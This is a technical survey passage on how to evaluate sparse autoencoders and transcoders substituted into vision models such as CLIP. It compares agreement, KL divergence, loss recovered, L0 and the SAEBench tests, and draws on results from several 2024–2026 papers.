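Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) report both scores for a CLIP model in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. In all twelve layers, they replaced the MLP (the small network that processes each token separately) with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse code. On icon images, zero-shot accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%, but agreement was 90.2%, so 9.8% of the answers changed, seven times the net loss of accuracy. The two equations above imply that between 1.4% and 5.6% of the images lost a correct answer and up to 4.2% gained one.

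Ding and colleagues use these transcoders to trace how CLIP recognises abstract concepts, such as "angry" from fire and a face. For about one image in ten, the substituted model gives a different answer from CLIP, so an explanation of its answer would not explain CLIP's. This level of agreement also came with a dense code, in which each transcoder keeps 1,024 latents active to predict a vector of 768 numbers.

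Agreement considers only the top answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of class probabilities, p from the original model and q from the substituted one:

KL = Σ p(c) × ln(p(c) / q(c)), summed over classes c

KL divergence is zero when the original and substituted models give identical probabilities. If the original model gives "fox" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 and the substituted model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the answer is the same but KL is 0.23. If the probabilities go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the answer changes but KL is only 0.0008. Because the two measures catch different failures, agreement on the top answer is better for explaining particular decisions, while KL is better when the model's confidence or second choice matters.

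Accuracy and KL can even lead to opposite conclusions. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders that predict each MLP's output from the sparse codes of its own layer and all earlier ones. When they replaced only the last MLP in a CLIP model, KL was about 0.01 on both CIFAR-100 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They then deleted the largest contribution that any single layer made to the prediction.

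After the deletion, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 61.3% to 59.7% and KL rose to 0.08. On COCO, accuracy dropped only from 43.3% to 43.0%, but KL rose to 0.16, twice the CIFAR-100 value. This may be because COCO scenes usually contain several objects, so probability can shift between plausible labels, or between wrong ones, without much effect on the number of correct answers. KL also depends on the list of classes and on how sharply the model separates them, so comparing it across datasets is risky.

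A loss can also improve while accuracy falls. When PatchSAE reconstructions replaced activations in CLIP, the model's contrastive loss fell from 1.962 to 1.885, but its ImageNet accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

### SpLiCE: near-original accuracy from a poor reconstruction

The best-known gap between reconstruction and accuracy comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024). Instead of learning a dictionary, SpLiCE builds one from 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases, taken from the captions of a large collection of web images. CLIP's text encoder turns each word or phrase into a direction.

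CLIP's image and text embeddings sit in separate regions of the shared space. To bring them together, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average concept embedding from each word, then rescale everything to length 1. For an image embedding z and a dictionary C, they look for non-negative weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

λ is set so that 5 to 20 words keep a non-zero weight, which turns an image into a short list of weighted words. The ImageNet class "curly-coated retriever", for instance, is represented as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Adding the average image embedding back and rescaling gives the reconstruction.

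Bhalla and colleagues compared this word dictionary with 15,000 random directions and a learned dictionary of the same size. The word dictionary came close to CLIP's own zero-shot accuracy and was clearly more accurate than either alternative. Yet the cosine similarity between its reconstructions and the original embeddings was often no higher than for reconstructions from random directions.

The SpLiCE paper proposes that CLIP embeddings contain both the meaning of an image and non-semantic "noise", such as camera orientation and lighting, and that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and drops the noise. The accuracy results are consistent with this, but they also have a simpler possible explanation. Zero-shot classification compares an image with sentence embeddings, and SpLiCE's dictionary comes from the same text encoder. Its reconstructions should therefore be most accurate in the directions that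 the test uses, whatever the rest of the embedding contains. Random directions lack this advantage, so they can match SpLiCE on cosine similarity and still do far worse on accuracy.

The test may also check very few of the embedding's 512 directions. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, answers depend on at most 99 of them, and a choice between two sentences depends on only one. Two SpLiCE results on photographs of celebrities each check a single direction. SpLiCE's accuracy was 97% on gender, compared with 98% for CLIP, and 88% on whether a person wears glasses, compared with 91%.

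SpLiCE decomposes CLIP's final output, so no later layers could use the content it loses. That content can matter only to tasks that use the embedding, and for some tasks it does. On ImageNet, SpLiCE did noticeably worse until Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary. Many of those classes are animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe. The original dictionary lost part of the difference between species, which is semantic information.

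SpLiCE also keeps some content that would be noise under the explanation. Its word lists for individual photographs include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which describe how someone took the picture. It seems to drop whatever a short list of common words can't express, which overlaps only partly with non-semantic content.

Some of the error may come from SpLiCE's assumption that embeddings add up, rather than from noise. Under this assumption, an image with two things in it has an embedding close to a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank one. The best weighted sum of the two separate embeddings had a cosine of about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined image. Some of the gap could be because the two images were shrunk and surrounded by blank space. Still, if the embeddings of the actual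 parts reach only 0.76, a sum of word embeddings could miss a lot that isn't noise.

One experiment shows that the words SpLiCE keeps carry the relevant information. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, zero-shot accuracy on glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell by one point. It is therefore reasonable to use SpLiCE to identify which words are enough to classify an image. Claiming that those words describe everything in the embedding would require a test that depends on far more of the embedding, such as retrieving one caption among thousands.

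### Replacing several layers at once

A single substitution gives every SAE a clean input. When a decomposition replaces several layers, the errors made in one layer become part of the input to the next. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this cascaded replacement. If ŷ is the transcoders' prediction of the MLP output at layer l, the altered residual stream x′ grows as

x′(l + 1) = x′(l) + ŷ(l)

where ŷ(l) depends on codes computed from the altered stream. (The formula leaves out attention, which stays as it was but also receives altered inputs.) Errors add up, and the transcoders also face inputs unlike those in their training, which came from the unaltered model.

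Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs for only the CLS token, only the patch tokens, or all tokens. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for transcoders with 128 active latents per token. CLIP-B/32 cuts images into larger patches than CLIP-B/16.

| Model and dataset | Original | CLS token, 12 layers | Patch tokens, 12 layers | All tokens, 12 layers | All tokens, last 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
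| B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 62.1 |
| B/32, COCO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 43.1 |
| B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 80.4 |
| B/16, CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| B/16, COCO | 43.6 | 43.6 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| B/16, ImageNet-100 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

Replacing the CLS token's MLPs barely reduced performance, even in all twelve layers. Nearly all of the drop came from replacing the patch tokens' MLPs, and most of it came from the earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the CLS token is robust because many layers contribute to it, so an error in any one of them matters less.

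Another explanation is that CLS-only replacement is an easy test. The patch tokens keep their own MLPs, and attention still moves information from them into the CLS token at every layer. Setting the CLS token's MLP outputs to zero as a control would show how much the model's accuracy depends on them. The closest evidence is from the last layer only, where deleting the largest contribution to the CLS token's output cut accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%. Accuracy therefore depends on that output, but the same may not hold for the eleven earlier layers.

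The good results for late layers also deserve less weight. In the last layer, the patch tokens' MLPs run after attention, so their output never reaches the CLS token and replacing it can't affect the answer.

Variance explained at individual layers predicted accuracy after full replacement poorly. Averaged over layers, it was between 85% and 95% in every experiment, including those that lost more than ten points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with B/16, two kinds of transcoder both explained 93.7% of the variance, but accuracy after full replacement was 62.5% for one and 58.8% for the other. On COCO with B/32, the kind that explained the least variance had the highest accuracy.

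Ding and colleagues also replaced all twelve MLPs in a B/32 model and lost 1.4 points, compared with 10.5 on CIFAR-100 here. The comparison is loose because the images differed, but density is a likely reason for the smaller loss. Their transcoders had eight times as many active latents and a dictionary four times as large. A full replacement can therefore stay close to the original model, but so far it has done so with a code that has more active entries than the vector it predicts has dimensions.

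### Image tokens and text tokens

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, add another choice of tokens. In LLaVA-NeXT, a CLIP encoder turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes them along with the question. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on five middle layers of that language model, using 1.2 million captioned images. The codes averaged five active latents out of about 32,000.

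On three sets of questions about images, accuracy fell slightly when sparse autoencoder reconstructions replaced the activations of the image tokens. When reconstructions replaced the activations of all tokens, accuracy fell close to chance and the model no longer gave coherent responses.

Rajaram and colleagues attribute the collapse to a data mismatch, since the SAEs were trained on captions and simple instructions while the benchmarks use harder multiple-choice questions. Their results on held-out captions give this explanation some support, because the same SAEs scored fairly well there on loss recovered, even with all tokens replaced. That measure is lenient, though, because it compares the SAE with zeroing the activations. The role of text tokens may also contribute to the collapse. They carry the question and the answer options, and the model produces its answer from the last of them,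 so an error there reaches the output directly.

The small drop in performance from replacing image tokens is harder to credit to the SAEs. In a separate experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions of images, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. By then the model seems to have moved the information it needs into the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs were at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a very bad reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm, though the model may still lose some accuracy there, since a coherent description can be wrong. Only the SAEs at layers 8 and 12 provide a demanding test, and running the three benchmarks with zeroed image tokens would show how demanding it is.

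### When accuracy rises above the original model's

Lim and colleagues used substitution to find out which latents matter for each class. For every class, they counted how many patches in its training images activated each latent, and ranked the latents by that count. They then ran the model with only the top latents for the image's class switched on, or with only those switched off.

Switching off a class's top latents reduced accuracy sharply. Switching off the same number of random latents, or latents common across the whole dataset, made little difference until many were switched off. This is good evidence that the latents typical of a class carry information that CLIP uses to recognise that class.

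Wang and colleagues repeated the test on eleven datasets with six kinds of SAE. On two of them, EuroSAT (satellite images) and DTD (textures), keeping only 50 latents per class gave higher accuracy than the original model.

| Dataset and SAE | Original model | Top 10 latents per class | Top 50 latents per class | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, sparsemax | 38.6 | 34.1 | 47.8 | 32.4 |
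| EuroSAT, TopK | 38.6 | 25.3 | 47.0 | 32.7 |
| DTD, sparsemax | 44.8 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 |
| DTD, TopK | 44.8 | 22.6 | 46.4 | 35.9 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to denoising, arguing that the top latents capture clear visual patterns and the others interfere. If so, an SAE should also help without class labels, but with all latents available, all six kinds of SAE scored below the original model on both datasets. The TopK SAE is especially relevant because it already keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each token, without using labels, and it still lost 5.9 points on EuroSAT and 9.0 on DTD.

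The gain more likely comes from the labels, because each class has its own mask and choosing one for a test image requires knowing the image's true class. The mask for "forest" keeps the latents typical of forests and removes those typical of rivers, which pushes the model towards answering "forest" whatever the image shows. One way to test this would be to apply the forest mask to images of rivers. If the model then answers "forest", the answer comes from the mask. Choosing the mask from the model's own first guess would avoid using the true class.

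But label information doesn't guarantee a gain. On the other nine datasets, accuracy with 50 latents per class was still lower than the original model's. On aircraft types it fell from 23.1% to 10.9%, probably because 50 latents are too few to tell similar aircraft apart. Some baselines also look wrong. The original CLIP model scores 32.4% on Caltech101, a set of common objects, whereas Lim and colleagues measured over 92% on each half of its classes.

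Accuracy can rise slightly even without training on labels. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the patch tokens' MLPs in the last five layers with one kind of transcoder, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.7% to 63.2% with B/32 and from 66.0% to 67.2% with B/16. Those transcoders were trained on CIFAR-100 images, so they may have adapted the model slightly to that dataset or removed variation that caused errors. These gains were among the best results from many combinations, and they are far smaller than the 9.2 points on EuroSAT.

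Whatever its cause, a gain in accuracy means that some of the model's answers have changed. A rise of 9.2 points means that at least 9.2% of them changed, so prediction agreement can't exceed 90.8%. This may help someone who wants a better classifier of satellite images, if the gain persists without the labels, but it makes the altered model less useful for studying why CLIP gets most satellite images wrong, because many of those mistakes are gone.

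## Which language-model measures fail on image models, and why?

Researchers who study language models usually judge a substitution by its effect on the model's loss. The cross-entropy loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0 when the model is certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. The unit is the nat. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for language-model SAEs, turn this loss into a score called loss recovered:

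loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the loss of the intact model, H* is the loss after substitution, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, loss recovered is (3.2 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 96%.

The score suits next-token prediction because the evaluator has few choices to make. The model was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and any text supplies the correct answers. The possible answers are the tokens in the model's fixed vocabulary, and its last layer already gives each one a number, called a logit, on the scale used in training. Ordinary text also tests many things at once, since grammar, facts and tone all affect which word comes next.

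Even for language models, zeroing is a baseline that is easy to beat. Setting the residual stream to zero at a layer destroys everything the model has computed up to there, so even a fairly poor reconstruction can undo most of the resulting increase in loss. A much smaller language model would also score well if its predictions replaced a large model's.

CLIP and DINO don't predict tokens. To calculate a loss for CLIP, an evaluator has to pick a task (usually ImageNet classification), a list of classes, a sentence for each class, and a rule for turning cosine similarities into logits. DINO also needs a trained classifier. The loss therefore depends partly on choices that are unrelated to the SAE.

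Vision-language models are an exception. They output text, so Rajaram and colleagues could compute loss recovered for LLaVA-NeXT in the usual way. The baseline could still make the measure unreliable for image tokens in later layers, where zeroing them did little harm to the model's descriptions, so H₀ and H may be close.

### CLIP's loss on a scale of 0.146 nats

In the evaluation tables of *Prisma*, the intact CLIP model has a loss of 6.762, and zeroing the activation usually raises it to 6.908. The higher loss is ln 1000, the loss of a model that gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability. The range between the intact model and the model with the activation zeroed is therefore usually 0.146 nats.

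A loss of 6.762 means that the model typically gave the correct class a probability of 0.116%, compared with 0.1% for a uniform guess. Yet the version of CLIP that Lim and colleagues tested classified 68% of ImageNet images correctly.

Both can be true if the logits were raw cosine similarities. CLIP normally multiplies each cosine by a learned factor, which its training caps at 100, before converting the results to probabilities. (The factor is the inverse of what is called the temperature.) Without it, the logits hardly differ. If the cosine for the correct class is 0.146 higher than for each of the other 999, then

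loss = ln(1 + 999 × e^(−0.146)) = 6.762

which matches the figure in the tables. With a factor of 100, the same lead gives a loss of about 0.0005. Raw cosines can't produce a low loss even for a perfect model. They range from −1 to 1, so the loss can't fall below ln(1 + 999 × e^(−2)) = 4.91.

The missing factor is inferred from these numbers. The model card for one of the released SAEs, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, identifies the CLIP model (an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp.XL) but doesn't give a temperature or a loss after substitution.

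Leaving out the factor also changes what the loss measures. When all the logits are close together, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ ln N − (s − s̄)

where N is the number of classes, s is the cosine for the correct class and s̄ is the average cosine over all classes. The loss then depends on the correct class's lead over the average class and almost ignores its closest rival, which is what decides the answer.

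Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.25 with the correct class, 0.24 with one rival and 0.10 with each of the other 998 classes. If the reconstruction raises the rival's cosine to 0.26, the model's answer becomes wrong. The loss computed from the raw cosines rises by only 0.00002, so loss recovered is 99.98%. If the cosines are first multiplied by 100, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31.

Such a short scale also makes percentages unstable. For one layer in the *Prisma* tables, zeroing the activation raises the loss by only about 0.006 nats, and the reported loss recovered is 135.77%. The extra 35.77% of 0.006 means that the reconstruction lowered the loss by only about 0.002 nats relative to the original model.

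Zeroing raises DINO's loss from 1.885 to about 7.2, a span of 5.3 nats, which is 36 times CLIP's. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.05 nats would therefore have a loss recovered of 99% on DINO, 66% on CLIP, and −733% at the CLIP layer where zeroing raises the loss by only 0.006 nats. We can't use these percentages to tell whether SAEs work better on DINO or on CLIP.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the *Prisma* group, reports the same losses of 6.762 and 6.908. It lists TopK SAEs with k = 64 for eleven layers of the residual stream. The SAEs explain between 68% and 83% of the variance, but all eleven recover 100.0% of the loss.

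The short scale could hide some damage, but probably not all of it. The table also lists a cosine of 1.0 for every layer in a column that appears to compare the model's final outputs, and cosines don't depend on the temperature. Other SAEs in the same appendix explain a similar share of the variance, but their values in that column go as low as 0.90. The reconstructions may never have reached the model's output. Replacing them with random vectors would test this, because the loss should rise sharply if the substituted vectors reach the output.

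### Similar scores for small and large errors

The steering paper also lists ReLU SAEs for the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 5, with an intact loss of about 3.41. These losses must use a different scale from the losses above, although both tables are for CLIP ViT-B/32. Raw cosines over 1,000 classes can't produce a loss above ln(1 + 999 × e²) = 8.91, but zeroing the output of layer 1 gives a loss of 16.3. The table below gives the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained with the strongest sparsity penalty, with the loss increase calculated from their figures.

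| Layer | Variance explained | Intact loss | Loss after substitution | Loss after zeroing | Loss recovered | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.4% | 0.089 |
| 1 | 81.7% | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.4% | 1.107 |
| 2 | 81.7% | 3.411 | 3.541 | 6.176 | 95.3% | 0.130 |
| 3 | 77.7% | 3.415 | 3.497 | 4.581 | 92.9% | 0.082 |
| 4 | 77.1% | 3.409 | 3.481 | 4.789 | 94.8% | 0.072 |
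| 5 | 76.8% | 3.409 | 3.470 | 5.142 | 96.5% | 0.061 |

Loss recovered is slightly higher at layer 1 than at layer 0, even though the loss increase is twelve times as large. The increase of 0.089 nats at layer 0 lowers the typical probability of the correct class by about 9%, while the increase of 1.107 nats at layer 1 lowers it by about 67%. The scores are similar because zeroing raises the loss by 0.93 nats at layer 0 and by 12.9 nats at layer 1.

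Zeroing the output of layer 1 gives a loss of 16.3, far worse than a uniform guess, so the model is confidently wrong rather than just missing information. That output may include a nearly constant vector that later layers depend on, perhaps one involved in massive activations. If so, zeroing removes that vector along with everything specific to the image, and an SAE then gets credit for restoring the vector.

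The simplest remedy is to report the loss increase, which clearly separates layers 0 and 1. It also shows that layer 2 has a larger increase than layer 3, despite its higher loss recovered. Variance explained wouldn't have revealed these differences. It is 81.7% at both layer 1 and layer 2, where the loss increases are 1.107 and 0.130, and it is lowest at layer 5, where the loss increase is smallest.

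The loss increase still depends on the logit scale. On the raw-cosine scale, destroying the activation completely raises the loss by only 0.146 nats, so an increase of 0.05 would be serious damage on that scale but minor on the one used here. An evaluator should therefore use the model's own temperature and report it. Even the intact model's loss of 3.41 looks high for a good classifier, so the increases in the table are best compared only with one another.

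Another remedy is mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over many images instead of zero. This removes only what varies between images, so an SAE gets no credit for reconstructing what is constant. Joseph and colleagues report results only for zeroing, so the scores for these rows under mean ablation are unknown, but the formula shows what different results would imply.

If mean ablation at layer 1 gave a loss of 6.9, about what uniform guessing gives, the SAE's score would fall from 91% to 68%. If it gave 5.0, the score would be 30%. If it gave less than 4.52, the score would be negative, meaning the SAE's reconstruction would raise the loss more than a constant vector would.

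Mean ablation would probably lower the score at layer 1 a lot, but it wouldn't make percentages comparable across layers, because each layer would still have its own denominator. At layer 0, a mean-ablation loss of 3.7 would reduce the score to 69%, even though the SAE adds only 0.089 nats to the loss. In a layer where substituting the average activation barely raises the loss, the denominator would be close to zero and could again produce scores like 135.77%.

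A uniform guess gives every layer the same baseline. If these losses cover 1,000 classes, the scores would be 97% at layer 0 and 68% at layer 1. These scores rank SAEs the same way the loss increase does, because every increase is divided by almost the same number. Mean ablation is more useful when reported alongside the loss increase, to show how much the model's predictions depend on that layer's image-specific content.

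### When reconstructions lower the loss

A score above 100% means that substitution lowered the loss. Joseph and colleagues found such scores for some SAEs in *Prisma*, and CLIP's contrastive loss also fell when Lim and colleagues substituted PatchSAE reconstructions.

One possible explanation is that CLIP learned from a wide variety of web images, while these SAEs learned from ImageNet. Such an SAE uses its latents for directions that vary a lot among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tends to drop directions that matter mainly for other images. On ImageNet, the dropped content may act as interference, so removing it lowers the loss. If this is right, the loss should rise when the same SAE reconstructs images unlike those in ImageNet, such as documents or screenshots.

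The loss can also fall while the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a CLIP embedding of length 1 consists of a part shared by all images, of length 0.8, and a perpendicular part specific to this image, of length 0.6, and that the shared part adds the same amount to every class's score. If the SAE shrinks the shared part by 5%, to 0.76, and CLIP then rescales the embedding to length 1, the specific part grows to 0.62. Every gap between two classes' scores widens by about 3%, which leaves each image's answer unchanged. On the raw-cosine scale, the correct class's average lead rises from 0.146 to 0.151, and loss recovered is 103%.

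In both cases the substituted model differs from the original, just as it does when accuracy rises. A faithful copy would have the same loss as the original and score 100%, so a score of 135.77% is as far from perfect as 64.23%.

Even a score of exactly 100% doesn't guarantee that the substituted model behaves like the original, because improvements on some images can cancel damage on others. KL divergence avoids both problems because it compares the substituted model's outputs with the original's rather than with the labels.

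### Why image codes are denser than text codes

Researchers also judge SAEs by L0, the number of active latents, but the levels usual for language models don't apply to image models. In *Prisma*, SAEs for CLIP's patch tokens often have 500 or more active latents, far above the 12 to 74 usual for GPT-2 Small. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues report 300 to 700 active latents per patch, 3 to 14 times as many as for language models.

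*Prisma* suggests that each image token carries more information than a text token, which is plausible. GPT-2's input at each position is one of 50,257 tokens, which takes under 16 bits to specify. CLIP ViT-B/32's input at each position is a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the patch holds much less information than 3,072 independent numbers would, but it can still show several objects, textures and edges at once.

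The gap between CLIP and GPT-2 is much smaller when active latents are counted per input instead of per token. CLIP uses 50 tokens per image, so 300 to 700 latents per token make 15,000 to 35,000 per image. A GPT-2 text of the maximum length has 1,024 tokens, so an average of 20 to 50 latents per token makes about 20,000 to 51,000. This overlap is consistent with CLIP representing an input with fewer tokens that each hold more information, but it doesn't prove it, because an image and a long text may not contain the same amount of information.

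Differences within CLIP also fit this explanation. Patches near the centre of the image, where photographers usually place the subject, activate more latents than patches at the edge. The CLS token starts with no information about the image and gains it layer by layer. In the SAEs in the table above, the CLS token activates about 3 latents at layer 0 and 31 at layer 5, while the average token activates 57 and 368.

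Visual content may also require more active latents than text. Brightness, position and orientation vary continuously, unlike whether a word is "Paris", and an SAE may need several latents to represent one such property. If so, L0 would be high even for patches that show very little, such as a smooth gradient of sky.

L0 may reflect the training methods as well as CLIP itself. For the MLP output of layer 0, weakening the sparsity penalty tenfold raised L0 from 57 to 598 and variance explained from 89% to 99%. Because L0 depends partly on the chosen penalty, a comparison between images and text should hold variance explained fixed.

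Sparser codes for CLIP are possible. The released SAE for the CLS token at layer 11 explains 84% of the variance with 64 active latents, according to its model card. Ro and colleagues explained about 90% of the variance in the patch tokens of a different CLIP model with around 30. The usual caveat about high-norm tokens applies to these scores, but they suggest that an L0 of 500 results from the training method as well as the images.

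Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing language-model SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. They also found that many scores depend strongly on L0, so a vision SAE with an L0 of 500 and a language SAE with an L0 of 50 can score differently because of that difference alone. Results from language models can't establish whether 20 to 200 is also the most interpretable range for image models.

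### Which SAEBench tests carry over

Loss recovered is one of eight tests in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on two language models. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight tests.

| Test | What it does | On an image model |
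|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Compares the loss after substitution with the loss after zeroing | Needs a chosen task and logit scale, unless the model outputs text |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent and predict where it is active | Needs a describing model that accepts images |
| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a labelled concept on the few latents most related to it | Carries over, given labelled images |
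| Feature absorption | Looks for gaps in a latent that other latents fill, using the first letters of words | Needs a visual hierarchy in place of spelling |
| RAVEL | Tries to change one fact about an entity without changing others | Needs a model that completes sentences |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents for dangerous biology and checks answers to exam questions | Needs a model that answers questions |
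| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deletes latents for a misleading cue that a classifier has learned to use | Carries over, given labelled images |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deletes latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work | Carries over, given labelled images |

The three tests that are easiest to adapt to image models need only an SAE, stored activations and labels. For sparse probing, an evaluator might test whether a single latent distinguishes images with stripes from images without them. For SCR, an evaluator could train a classifier on photographs in which all waterbirds appear over water, delete the latents for water, and check whether the classifier now recognises waterbirds on land.

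The feature absorption measure needs more adaptation. In language, a latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on a few such words because another latent encodes both the word and its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. In images, a "dog" latent might not activate on poodles because a "poodle" latent also encodes that they are dogs. Testing for this would need images labelled with both the general and the specific category.

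RAVEL and unlearning tests require a model that generates text. In RAVEL, for example, an edit might be meant to make a language model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still names French as the language spoken there. CLIP and DINO can't be tested this way because they don't generate text. Both tests could be run on a vision-language model, but they would then measure how the combined model answers, not how its image encoder works.

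### How reliable these tests are for language models

A measure that can be applied to image models may still be a poor one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether six SAEBench measures give the same score when repeated, improve as an SAE trains, and rank SAEs correctly when the true directions are known. Two of the six were versions of sparse probing, and the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

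In the first check, Chanin scored one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be to show a real difference. For sae-probes with one latent, the average score was 0.763 and the required difference was 0.004. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, the average was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, so one SAE would need to score nearly twice as high as another to show a real difference.

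The second check followed four SAEs through training. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 10 latents deleted, a standard setting, SCR still fell for two of the four.

For the third check, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the first 4,096 true directions with exactly the right activations. With 10 latents deleted, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. With 500 deleted, the correlation between SCR scores and how well an SAE matched the true directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For TPP with 10 deleted, the correlation was about zero.

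Sparse probing did much better. For single directions within the SAE's range, its scores correlated with the true match at 0.49 to 0.76, depending on how many latents the classifier used. But it stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, the classifier's accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

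Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, two of the three tests that image researchers could adopt most easily. That leaves sparse probing as the best candidate. The result also weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on five SAEBench tests, including SCR and TPP.

Small differences between designs are hard to detect even with the better tests. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. On several others, the best variant was different for each random start.

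Plain squared error separated SAEs more cleanly than any other measure in the audit. On image models, though, it can mostly reflect one dominant direction in the activations, so its precision doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. The audit's training comparisons also used only one language model, and its artificial activations may lack whatever makes real ones difficult.

Comparing SAEs from different image models is a problem even on a benchmark designed for images. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) scored 60 SAEs on seven measures, one of which tests whether a latent's activity forms coherent regions in an image. The SAEs came from five vision transformers of the same size, all using the same ImageNet images. The choice of image model explained over 60% of the variation in five of the seven measures, and over 90% in three. The SAEs' settings were the largest factor only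 for reconstruction error.

The Masked Autoencoder is a model trained to fill in hidden patches of images. None of its SAEs had latents with more spatial structure than chance, whatever the settings, while SAEs for the other four models had many such latents. A researcher who tested an SAE design only on the Masked Autoencoder could wrongly blame the design for the lack of spatial structure.

Gohil and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.70 across image models between reconstruction error and how well the SAEs preserved task performance. They conclude that reconstruction error alone can't be used to compare vision SAEs. However, a negative correlation is also what we would expect if lower error went with better preservation. Their conclusion follows only if they reversed one of the scores when calculating the correlation, so that a higher number meant a better result on both.

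The image model dominates regardless of that sign. This resembles the problem with loss recovered, where the increase in loss from zeroing activations depends on the model and layer rather than on the SAE. Comparing SAE designs therefore requires the same image model, layer and tokens for each design, and ideally several random starts. A claim that one design is better for vision in general would need the same ranking on several image models.

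## Does image-text retrieval survive the decomposition?

In zero-shot classification, CLIP chooses among short sentences that mostly name different things. In image-text retrieval, it has to find a photograph's own caption among many others, some of which describe very similar scenes.

Image-to-text retrieval ranks all captions by their cosine similarity to one image, and text-to-image retrieval ranks all images by their similarity to one caption. Recall at k (R@k) is the share of queries whose true match is among the first k results. If the true matches of four queries come 1st, 3rd, 8th and 40th, R@1 is 25%, R@5 is 50% and R@10 is 75%. In COCO, each image has five captions, and evaluators usually count an image query as correct if any of the five is in the top k. Each caption has only one correct image, so text-to-image scores are lower.

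R@k also depends heavily on the number of candidates. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports an R@1 of 74% for CLIP ViT-L/14 on COCO, averaged over both directions, with 256 pairs at a time. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.4% from image to text and 36.5% from text to image for the same model on the COCO validation set.

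### How a small error can change the ranking

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for "dog", "car" and the colour of a collar (positive for red, negative for blue). A photograph of a dog in a red collar has the embedding (1, 0, 0.1), and an SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0, −0.1). The squared error is 4% of the original's squared length.

| Text | Embedding | Score with original | Score with reconstruction |
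|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "car" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "dog in a red collar" | (1, 0, 0.3) | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| "dog in a blue collar" | (1, 0, −0.3) | 0.97 | 1.03 |

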